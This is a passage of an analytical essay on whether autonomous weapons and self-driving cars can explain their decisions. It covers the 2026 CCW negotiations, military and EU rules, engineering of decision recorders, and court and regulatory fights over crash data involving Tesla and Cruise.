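In August the chair suggested making the paragraph stricter by removing the qualifier "adequate", which he considered ambiguous, and extending predictability from a weapon's operation to its effects. On 2 September he told delegates that some of them still found the terms "problematic" but others considered them a crucial condition for using the weapons lawfully. He asked delegates to compromise on wording instead of arguing again about deletion.

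The next morning he circulated a revised draft that kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see the paragraph's terms as agreed under IHL or as having a shared interpretation. He also changed the paragraph's opening, which would have required states to ensure that people understood the weapons. He thought this difficult to guarantee, so the new version would require only that people could understand them.

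### Who backed the word and who resisted it

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms, with a separate reason for each. It argued that commanders need predictability to judge an attack's effects in advance, and reliability for that judgement to hold each time. Afterwards, a state needs traceability and explainability to investigate effectively and establish individual accountability. Pakistan's delegate called the four terms the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama also supported the paragraph on 2 September.

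Russia objected that nobody had defined the concepts or shown how they would work in practice, and offered to help define them. The United States said it could work with most of the ideas in this part of the text if the text tied them to compliance with IHL. But it had a "more fundamental concern" about the terminology of paragraph 39(c) and preferred to delete it. Israel supported deletion. It objected mainly to "traceable" because it could not tell what standard the word set or how that standard related to IHL.

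Other states wanted to soften the paragraph. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Turkey argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for learning systems, or for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability and that it would consider any qualifier.

The United Kingdom was unusual in preferring "explainability" to "traceable". Its delegate said that engineers who call an AI system traceable generally mean that someone can reconstruct its life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, not that someone can trace an attack back to the person accountable for it. Because the engineers' meaning is close to explainability, the delegate suggested using that word alone. The chair's draft the next day used only "traceable" instead.

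The British comment gives some support to Russia's complaint, since two of the four terms could mean nearly the same thing to one delegation and quite different things to Pakistan. Nottingham University, an observer, tried to solve this problem with definitions. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, its delegate defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as understanding these, and the system's performance, "under foreseeable conditions of use".

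The Nottingham definition of explainability is clear, but it would not guarantee an explanation of the strike on the ambulance. A manufacturer could show that it understood how the munition generally performs on roads without being able to explain the score the munition gave to one vehicle. The definition would have to refer to particular decisions to cover the strike.

Chile, Austria, Peru, Pakistan and Stop Killer Robots said on the record that they regretted the removal of "explainable" from the draft. Most of them accepted the draft anyway, because losing the whole text would have been worse for them. Peru said it would want the word restored if other states reopened the paragraph to delete more of it.

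Utrecht University had proposed keeping the substance of the four adjectives without using the words themselves. Its delegate thought the text already covered predictability, reliability and explainability in other paragraphs but barely covered traceability, and therefore suggested adding a sentence to the paragraph on incidents. It said that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient "to recount and review" how a system functioned. This sentence might have been more useful to an inquiry than any of the four adjectives, because investigators can check whether a log exists.

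The chair's next draft went in the opposite direction, cutting the paragraph on incidents down to what he called its essence so as not to interfere in states' internal affairs. The British delegate noticed that the words about investigation and reporting were gone and the sentence no longer made clear what the mechanisms were for. Russia wanted to replace "must" with "are encouraged to". The United States suggested "need to", because it reserved "must" for existing legal obligations and did not think this was one. Pakistan and Ukraine had argued the day before that the duty to investigate is already customary law. The two sides may have had different duties in mind, since a state can accept that it must investigate alleged war crimes and still deny that it must maintain a mechanism for every incident with an autonomous weapon.

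### What the experts adopted, and what the Review Conference did with it

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a final round of closed negotiations. There is no sign that the word "explainable" was restored. The following week, the chair described a range of measures to reduce risk, underpinned by a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood", but his account, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, did not mention explainability. Writers who rely on the July draft may wrongly report that states agreed to explainability. States were still trying to change the paragraph on predictability and traceability on the eve of adoption, so anyone who wants to cite the group on either should also quote the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

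The phrase "can be understood" would still rule out a weapon that nobody could understand under any circumstances. But it concerns use and anticipated effects, so a state could meet the requirement before launch and be unable to explain a particular strike afterward.

Shortly before adoption, Turkey gave an even narrower reading of the text. It said that wherever the elements use "must", they reflect only the obligations that each state already has. It added that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey's reading does not bind other states, but it shows how a government might answer a request from the families of the people in the ambulance.

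Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide the next step. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, had proposed negotiations leading to a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year for two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

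The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but left its legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. In September, Russia had said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The experts can discuss the word "explainable" again in 2027, but the states that resisted it can still block it.

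### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC would go further than any of these drafts. Since 2021 it has called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which it considers unpredictable and therefore likely to be indiscriminate. Under existing law, the lack of an explanation mainly makes an inquiry harder, but this proposal would bar a state from using a weapon it couldn't explain.

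What the proposal covers depends on how states read "sufficiently" and "effects". An engineer can completely explain the effect of the munition's warhead. In a wider sense, the selection of the ambulance as a target is also an effect, and the ICRC's concern with indiscriminate attacks suggests that it means to include target selection. A state that wanted to keep its weapons could read "effects" as covering only the warhead, so a treaty based on this proposal would need to name target selection explicitly.

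In its August paper, the ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It reasons that a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. These limits would make some errors less likely, whether or not anyone could explain how those errors happened. They might not have saved the ambulance, because the munition was meant to hit military trucks, which are probably military by nature, and it misidentified the ambulance as one.

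### United States policy

Armed forces can write their own rules without waiting for the Geneva talks, and several have. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version appears to be the one dated 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) still cites in a working paper on how autonomous weapons select their targets. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

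The directive requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not require anyone to explain a particular engagement. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and lawyers must review them at both stages. The munition in the ambulance case picks its own target after launch, so it would probably need this approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

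The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, come closer to requiring explanation. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", its development and its operational methods. It also calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". From such documents, an investigator could learn which images the munition's makers had used to train its network and whether any showed ambulances, but not which features of this ambulance produced the score.

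In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The strategy prioritizes speed, treats slow testing and certification as obstacles, and allows officials to waive requirements that do not come from statute. It does not appear to have repealed the 2020 principles or the directive, but both are internal policy, so it seems officials could waive them too. Congress can monitor some of this because it has required the department to report changes to the directive and to report annually on the autonomous weapons it approves.

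### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO uses the word that the Geneva experts dropped, listing "explainability and traceability" among the six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy. The revised strategy of 2024 kept the principle, which commits members to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods and through checks at NATO or national level. The United States and Turkey accepted this principle as NATO members, yet in Geneva one tried to delete the paragraph containing similar terms and the other asked to qualify it. This may be because a NATO principle is a political commitment among allies, while words in a CCW text could end up in a treaty that adversaries and courts would invoke.

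The British rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry and the armed forces must follow. JSP 936 implements five ethical principles from 2022. One of these, "understanding", requires "relevant individuals" to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in the means for them to do so. The principle therefore covers a single output, such as the label "military truck" on one vehicle. But it doesn't specify whether the relevant individuals include an investigator who arrives a month later, or how deep the understanding must go.

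| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to investigate war crimes and take precautions | All states, at least in their core | The state's own commanders and courts; occasionally an international court |
| Article 36 weapons review | Parties to Additional Protocol I | The state that wants the weapon |
| CCW elements of September 2026 | Nobody | Nobody |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US defence department | Senior officials and lawyers in the department, with reports to Congress |
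| Pentagon "traceable" principle | The US defence department, as policy | The department |
| NATO principle | Members, politically | Each member; a NATO review board advises |
| UK JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence, and suppliers through their contracts | Designated senior officers in the ministry |

Government and alliance policies come closest to requiring an explanation, but the government or alliance that wrote them can change them when it likes. The duties that a state can't repeal by itself never mention explanation. In nearly every row of the table, the force that used the weapon, or its own government, also judges whether the force complied. Road law has gaps too, but after a death a car maker usually isn't its own regulator.

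### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company is responsible for them. The Act's logging and information duties for high-risk systems therefore do not apply to European forces' use of the munition, and neither does the right to an explanation in Article 86.

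The exclusion depends on a system's purpose. Suppose the company that wrote the munition's recognition software also sold it to a police force for tracking vehicles. The Act would cover the police version, and its logging and information duties would apply if that use counted as high-risk. Those duties wouldn't apply to the army's use of the same network. A company that sells one product for both purposes must still comply with the Act for the civilian version, so some armed forces may get the documentation because a civilian buyer was entitled to it.

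One reason the Act's recitals give for the exclusion is that national security remains the responsibility of member states. They also describe public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Unlike the carve-out for cars, this exclusion includes no instruction to consider the Act's requirements when writing other rules. Public international law does not yet contain a duty to explain.

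## Recording enough to explain a decision later

Whatever the law requires, investigators can't explain a decision if the machine didn't store the data they need. Engineers have to choose what to record before anyone knows which decision will need explaining. Carmakers designed the recorders now in most cars for studying impacts rather than decisions.

### Crash recorders, control logs and decision records

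An event data recorder stores a few seconds of vehicle data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. American rules long specified five seconds before the crash at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings of each quantity instead of about ten. After petitions for reconsideration, the agency published a slower schedule in the Federal Register (2026). A four-year phase-in starts in September 2028, and only a quarter of the relevant vehicles that a manufacturer builds in the first year must comply.

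In the invented taxi case, the taxi braked for about 0.7 seconds before it hit the woman. A recorder that takes two readings a second would take one or two in that time, and one that takes ten would take about seven. Either could show how hard the taxi braked, but not that it braked late, because a crash recorder stores nothing about the surroundings. These recorders also typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of work for the UK transport department. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not be that severe, so the taxi's recorder might not store anything.

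A control log shows whether a person or the automated system was driving. The device that keeps it is called a data storage system for automated driving. It writes a time-stamped entry when the automated system switches on or off, asks a person to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a severe fault. The log is valuable when control passes between the system and a driver. In a taxi with no driver, it would mostly confirm that the automated system was driving, which is already known.

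Besides keeping a control log, the UN's version must now save a stretch of continuous data when a trigger such as a collision occurs. An April 2026 correction to both UN drafts, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, so an investigator could at least see the umbrella.

A full decision record would contain the sensor input, the detected objects with their labels and scores, their predicted paths, the chosen plan, the software and model version, and settings such as the confidence threshold. For the taxi, it would include the 1.6 seconds when the label was "roadside object". Investigators could then rerun the network to find out why it produced that label, which the record alone would not show.

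| Record | What happened? | How did it come about? | Why this and not something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder | The vehicle's own motion, if the recorder triggers | Very little | No |
| Control log | Who or what was driving | Handovers and detected faults | No |
| Decision record | Yes | Mostly, module by module | Not by itself, but it makes a rerun possible |

### What an exact replay needs

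In an exact replay, engineers run the same software on the same inputs and get the same outputs. For that they need:

- the sensor data as the software received it, with the arrival time of every frame
- all other inputs, such as the map, the satellite position and any messages from a remote operator
- the contents of the software's memory when the recording begins, since a module that has tracked an object for ten frames may treat the eleventh differently
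- the exact software build, the network's weights, the settings and the camera calibration
- the starting values, or seeds, of any random number generators, which some planning modules use to try out candidate paths
- the same type of processor and supporting libraries, or evidence that others give the same results
- the original outputs, without which nobody can tell whether the replay succeeded

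Each recording can include a short identifier for the weights and the build instead of full copies, as long as the manufacturer archives every version it has put on the road.

Even with all of this, two runs can differ. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add a long list affects the last digits of the total. A graphics processor splits these sums among thousands of parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. The same image might therefore score 0.8500001 on one run and 0.8499999 on the next. The difference rarely matters, but with an attack threshold of 0.85 it would determine whether a munition dived. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually makes the computation slower.

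Timing can make a larger difference. Suppose the taxi's software changes a label only after three consecutive frames agree, and restarts the count if a frame arrives late. On the street, a busy processor made one frame late, which delayed the change of label by three frames, or a tenth of a second. At 50 km/h the taxi travels 1.4 metres in that time. When engineers replay the recording on an idle computer, no frame is late, so the simulated taxi brakes 1.4 metres sooner and hits the woman at about 23 km/h instead of 29. If the recording doesn't include the frames' arrival times, the engineers might conclude that the real taxi's brakes were slow.

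An inexact replay can still be useful if investigators repeat it. If 990 of 1,000 reruns produce "roadside object", the mistake doesn't depend on rounding or timing. If only 30 do, the mistake probably depends on one of them, and retraining the network may be the wrong repair.

### Thirty seconds of video

The sensor data takes up by far the most space. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels at 12 bits a pixel comes to 3.1 megabytes. At 30 frames a second, one camera produces 93 megabytes a second and eight cameras produce about 750. California requires automated vehicles to store the 30 seconds before a collision, which for eight cameras comes to about 22 gigabytes uncompressed. An hour takes 2.7 terabytes, not counting radar or laser data.

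An entry in a control log might need 16 bytes for the time, the type of event and a few details. A taxi that logged 200 events a day would use just over a megabyte a year. The 30 seconds of video take up as much space as 1.4 billion such entries.

The software's outputs fall between these extremes. If the taxi tracks 100 objects and stores about 300 bytes per object in every frame for its label, score, position and predicted path, 30 seconds of outputs take up about 27 megabytes. That is roughly an eight-hundredth of the size of the video, so a manufacturer has a reason to keep the outputs and discard the inputs. The International Telecommunication Union's data protocol for automated driving (ITU, 2022) concentrates on outputs and outcomes because its purpose is to monitor driving behaviour.

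An outputs-only log makes a decision hard to explain, because investigators could read the label "roadside object" but would have no image to compare it with or run through the network again. Recording the scores of rejected labels as well would take only a few more bytes and would help. The log might then show that "pedestrian" had scored 0.58 when the threshold was 0.60. If the threshold had been 0.50 before the engineer raised it, investigators would know that the software would have reported a pedestrian under the old setting. They still wouldn't know why the score was only 0.58.

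Compression reduces the storage needed to keep the inputs. Lossless compression, which preserves every pixel value, might halve the 22 gigabytes. Ordinary video compression could shrink them fiftyfold, to about 450 megabytes, by discarding detail that people hardly notice. But a neural network may be sensitive to that detail, so it could label the compressed image correctly even though it mislabelled the original. Engineers could avoid this mismatch by giving the network compressed images during driving as well, but compression takes time and might make the network less accurate.

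### Triggers and overwriting

Storage is limited, so recorders usually write in a loop and overwrite the oldest data. At 750 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte drive holds about 22 minutes. A trigger makes the recorder keep the data around an event, and if the trigger is missed, that data is overwritten. If the taxi clipped a cyclist's wheel, detected no collision and drove on, the video would be gone within half an hour.

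A more sensitive trigger fills the drive with recordings of harmless events. If the drive reserved a terabyte for 44 protected recordings of 22 gigabytes each, a taxi that braked hard twice a day would fill that space in about three weeks. Manufacturers of heavy vehicles face a similar problem. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the international carmakers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that a vehicle must keep for several months. They also argue that two other triggers, a vehicle's last stop and the activation of its safety systems, are unreliable signs of a crash. Both associations have an interest in recording less, but the taxi calculation supports their objection to using deceleration.

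In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a recording trigger based on time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When the taxi detected the woman 30 metres ahead, the time to collision was about 2.2 seconds. Such a trigger could preserve near misses, which may reveal the same fault as a fatal crash. But if the recorder takes its list of obstacles from the perception and prediction modules, it may not be triggered by a "roadside object" that the software predicts will stay out of the way. The error that needs explaining would then also prevent the recording. A trigger that used raw radar distances wouldn't depend on how the software labelled the object, but many parked vans would also set it off.

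A crash can also damage the recorder. To store images for seven seconds after an impact, it needs power for that long. The UN working group on recorders agreed on wording about power and communication failures in February 2026 but left fire-resistant storage unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Fire-resistant storage matters in an electric taxi because the battery can catch fire.

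### Clocks that disagree

A vehicle may have several recorders with separate clocks, and investigators have to align their timestamps. Suppose the taxi had carried a safety driver. The control log shows that she took over 0.9 seconds before the impact, and the crash recorder shows that braking began 0.7 seconds before it. She seems to have braked, but if the clocks could be half a second apart, the system may have started braking before she took over.

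The UN regulation on crash recorders for cars makes this harder. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the date and time of an event from the data it covers, along with the vehicle's location and information about the driver. These exclusions protect privacy, but they leave investigators without a time to match against the control log. Investigators can use the impact as a common reference if both devices registered it. Engineers can also have each recorder regularly store the other's clock reading, which takes a few bytes.

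### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. In a 2016 Robohub article, *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars*, Winfield had already imagined a driverless car killing a teenage cyclist. In one version, the car's logs follow an industry standard and independent experts find the fault within days. In the other, the police depend on the manufacturer, which declines to share the technical details.

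Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. They call the box "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy such robots without one. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues would like a robot to use the box to answer a user's question about what it just did, but they admit in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.

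The box holds one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, one that summarises the box's contents, and as many operational records as fit. When it is full, each new operational record replaces the oldest. The operational records can include camera frames, sound, sensor values, and both the position the software told a motor to reach and the position it actually reached. By comparing the two positions, an investigator can tell a bad decision from a mechanical failure. Each record gives the time on both the robot's clock and the box's, in case they differ. The draft's sample data shows why this is needed, because a summary dated 20 April 2022 gives 1 May as the date of the latest record.

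The draft also has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but this field is optional, as are all the sensor and motor fields. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the draft while recording almost nothing that would help an inquiry. The checksum on each record can reveal accidental damage, but it isn't cryptographic, so someone could alter a record and recalculate the checksum to match.

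An earlier paper, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), predicted that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would reveal "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible if the reasoning consists of written rules, because the record would show which rule applied. But the internal states of a neural network are millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. There is also little need to record them, since an exact replay would regenerate them from the inputs.

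At least one working version seems to have existed by 2022. The sample record in the draft standard lists the software PyEBB 1.2 on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. A NAO is much simpler than a car with eight cameras, and no carmaker or armed force appears to have adopted the standard.

### When the recorder is inside a weapon

A self-driving taxi usually survives a collision with a pedestrian, but a loitering munition blows itself up, along with any recorder on board. A conventional aircraft recorder has armoured memory that can survive a crash, but it weighs several kilograms, more than some loitering munitions weigh.

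The munition could instead transmit its data before impact. Suppose it has a heat-sensing camera that records 640 by 512 pixels at 14 bits a pixel and 30 frames a second. Sending the full video would require a link of about 138 megabits a second, far more than a small military radio is likely to offer. But the munition could send only the patch of the image that its network classifies. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels comes to about 7 kilobytes, which a link of one megabit a second could carry in 0.06 seconds. The label, score, threshold and software version would add perhaps a hundred bytes. In the ambulance case, investigators would then have the exact image that scored 0.91 and could run the same network on it.

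However, the message may not get through. Enemies jam radio links, and one reason to make a weapon autonomous is that it can keep operating without one. A force may also order radio silence because a transmission can reveal where the munition or its launcher is. Strikes in the most heavily contested areas, where nobody can watch, are therefore the least likely to leave a record.

Some munitions fail to explode and fall into enemy hands, where a readable log might reveal the launch site, the route and the kinds of target the force was looking for. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that an adversary could also exploit the interfaces to audit trails to learn how an algorithm works and attack it. To reduce the danger, the munition can encrypt each entry with a public key, while the private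 key needed to read it stays at headquarters. Deleting the log instead would destroy evidence about the failure and protect only some of the secrets, because the captured munition would still contain the recognition network.

The launcher or command system can keep a good deal without any of these risks. Before launch, it can store the software build, the network's weights, the target list, the threshold, the search area and time limit, the results of sensor checks, the intelligence the unit relied on, and the name of the person who authorised the launch. In the ambulance case, these records would show the threshold and the time of the launch, but not the score or the image. Investigators could test the same build on other pictures of ambulances to learn whether it tends to confuse them with trucks, but they couldn't replay the decision itself.

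### Audit trails for a tribunal

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Eric Horvitz served, included an abridged version of *Key Considerations* as an appendix to its March 2021 final report. In the extended version, Horvitz and colleagues consider a soldier who uses an AI-enabled weapon with a result that violates the law of war. They write that a military tribunal "should be able to re-create what happened" from audit trails and other documentation. They recommend logging a system's actions, along with the inputs and internal states that mattered in reaching them. They accept that this makes systems more expensive, and that limits on bandwidth, computing and storage will force engineers to choose what to keep.

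They also say that accountability would be "elusive if not impossible" unless policies require such technology and are enforced. The commission's chapter on weapons is less strict. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* concludes that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that autonomous weapons are safe, reliable and used lawfully. The full chapter adds that such weapons operate within the same general parameters as human command and control systems, which are "specifically designed to ensure accountability". A command system can show who ordered the launch, but it would not meet the standard that Horvitz and colleagues set because it can't recreate what happened inside a munition after the link was lost.

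The call has had few publicly known results. No published American rule, including the Pentagon's "traceable" principle, appears to require a weapon to store enough data for a tribunal to reconstruct a strike. Utrecht University's proposal for operational logs would have come close to requiring this, but the chair's next draft in Geneva did not adopt it.

Decisions are easier to record with decision-support systems, because these commonly run on computers that survive the attack. A force can keep the image, the recommendation, the officer's approval and how long the officer took to give it. Some developers accept that such records should be kept. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, counts monitoring, auditing and logging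 as part of traceability. Horvitz and colleagues propose that auditors examine the human and the system together. If the log showed that an officer had spent 15 seconds on each of 40 targets before approving them, an inquiry would have to ask whether the officer had made a decision at all.

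## Obtaining the record

Suppose the taxi and the munition in the invented cases both stored everything an inquiry needs. The taxi's record is on a drive in the car and on the company's servers, and the munition's is on a military network. In both cases, the organisation that may be to blame also holds the evidence.

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. This helps people who crash their own cars, but the injured woman doesn't own the taxi, and the Act doesn't cover data that a car sends to its maker. She depends on people who can compel the company to release the data. Police can get a warrant, and NHTSA can demand documents. If she sues, a court can order each side to give the other relevant evidence before trial, which is called discovery. But discovery works poorly if the company says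 that the evidence doesn't exist.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

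Evidence at the trial showed that the car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it didn't have it. According to an August 2025 report in The Washington Post, the plaintiffs then enlisted a self-described hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla later acknowledged in court that its servers had held a copy all along. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla replied that it had made a mistake and had not known the data was there, the Associated Press reported.

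Tesla blamed the driver, who was overriding the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much of the punitive award was a response to the missing data. The plaintiffs' lawyers did make trust in Tesla a theme, and argued in closing that even the name "Autopilot" showed the company was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

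Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, and the company appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features and that the punitive damages were excessive. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to erase the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would be about $128 million. The appeal is pending, and Tesla could win on grounds unrelated to how it handled the data.

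### What Cruise left out

In the Cruise case, the regulator received the evidence within a day, but with a misleading description. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

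*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes what Cruise told NHTSA. On a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but because of technical difficulties the part with the dragging didn't play. That afternoon Cruise filed a report that was supposed to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but it also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not correct the report, and it left the dragging out of another report ten days after the crash.

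California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In January 2024 a law firm hired by Cruise published its findings in a report that also disclosed a Justice Department inquiry (Liedtke, 2024). The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had set out to mislead them. But that November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met its obligations for three years. The charge was for leaving out an event Cruise knew about, not for failing to explain why the software had missed the woman.

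### Tesla's redactions in the United States

Even when a company tells a regulator everything, it can ask the regulator to keep the information confidential. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but in the public versions Tesla blacked out the crash narrative, the software version and the field describing where the system was designed to operate. NHTSA can read the full reports.

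Tesla argues in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA, that releasing data on eight crashes would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. It also claimed competitive harm in 2025, when The Washington Post sued for crash data (Hurd, *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*, 2025).

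The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts confidential commercial information. Courts ask mainly whether the company keeps the information private and whether the agency promised to do the same. In *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), a requester argued that leaks and news stories had already exposed similar information from Tesla, but the judge still upheld the secrecy (U.S. Department of Justice summary). In April 2026, another judge ruled in the Post's case that crash narratives and software versions were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown what harm releasing the operating-area data would cause (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

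Tesla's argument has some merit, because a rival could use version numbers to compare the crash records of successive releases. But safety researchers and victims want to make the same comparison. If the taxi's maker redacted the software version, the injured woman couldn't find out whether other pedestrians were hit after an engineer raised the confidence threshold. Waymo generally leaves the narratives in its reports readable, which suggests that a company can disclose them and stay in business. Judges applying the exemption don't have to weigh the public's interest in safety, so their rulings don't settle whether the secrecy is justified.

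A victim who sues can still get the full version of a redacted report through discovery. But judges often issue a protective order that forbids the lawyers to share what they receive, so the next victim may have to repeat the process.

### The sealed safety file in Europe

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system despite its name. RDW announced that the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June it said the system was "at least as safe". It published no data to support either statement and told Reuters that releasing details of its review would violate Tesla's commercial secrets.

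Reuters obtained correspondence between Tesla and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, through a public-records request. *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, published in August, reports that a Tesla employee asked RDW in April 2025 to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document. The employee added that Tesla could provide no more information until RDW settled the matter. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has not withheld anything at Tesla's request. Regulators in six other European countries also refused to release test data.

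Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who helped shape European rules on automated driving, told Reuters that he saw no reason why details of the tests couldn't be public. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected that the public had to trust that the authorities had "done their homework".

A regulator that promises secrecy may learn more from a company, and Tesla's email shows how a company can hold back information until it gets that promise. But RDW could have refused approval if Tesla didn't cooperate. RDW also hasn't explained how the results of its own tests could reveal a trade secret. Tesla's source code might help a competitor, but it is harder to see how a count of test drivers' interventions would. Norway's road authority released a little more than the others, telling drivers that Tesla's published statistics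 make the cars look safer than the data that regulators are reviewing does.

*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla pressed RDW, the Dutch regulator, to scale back its review and balked at a €365,000 bill. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December (ETSC's *Q&A*, 2026). If they approve it and one of the cars later crashes, investigators will want the review file to learn whether anyone had tested the car in a similar situation.

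### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Council of the EU, 2024) keeps that rule but makes it easier for claimants to get evidence and lets them win some cases in which nobody can explain the failure.

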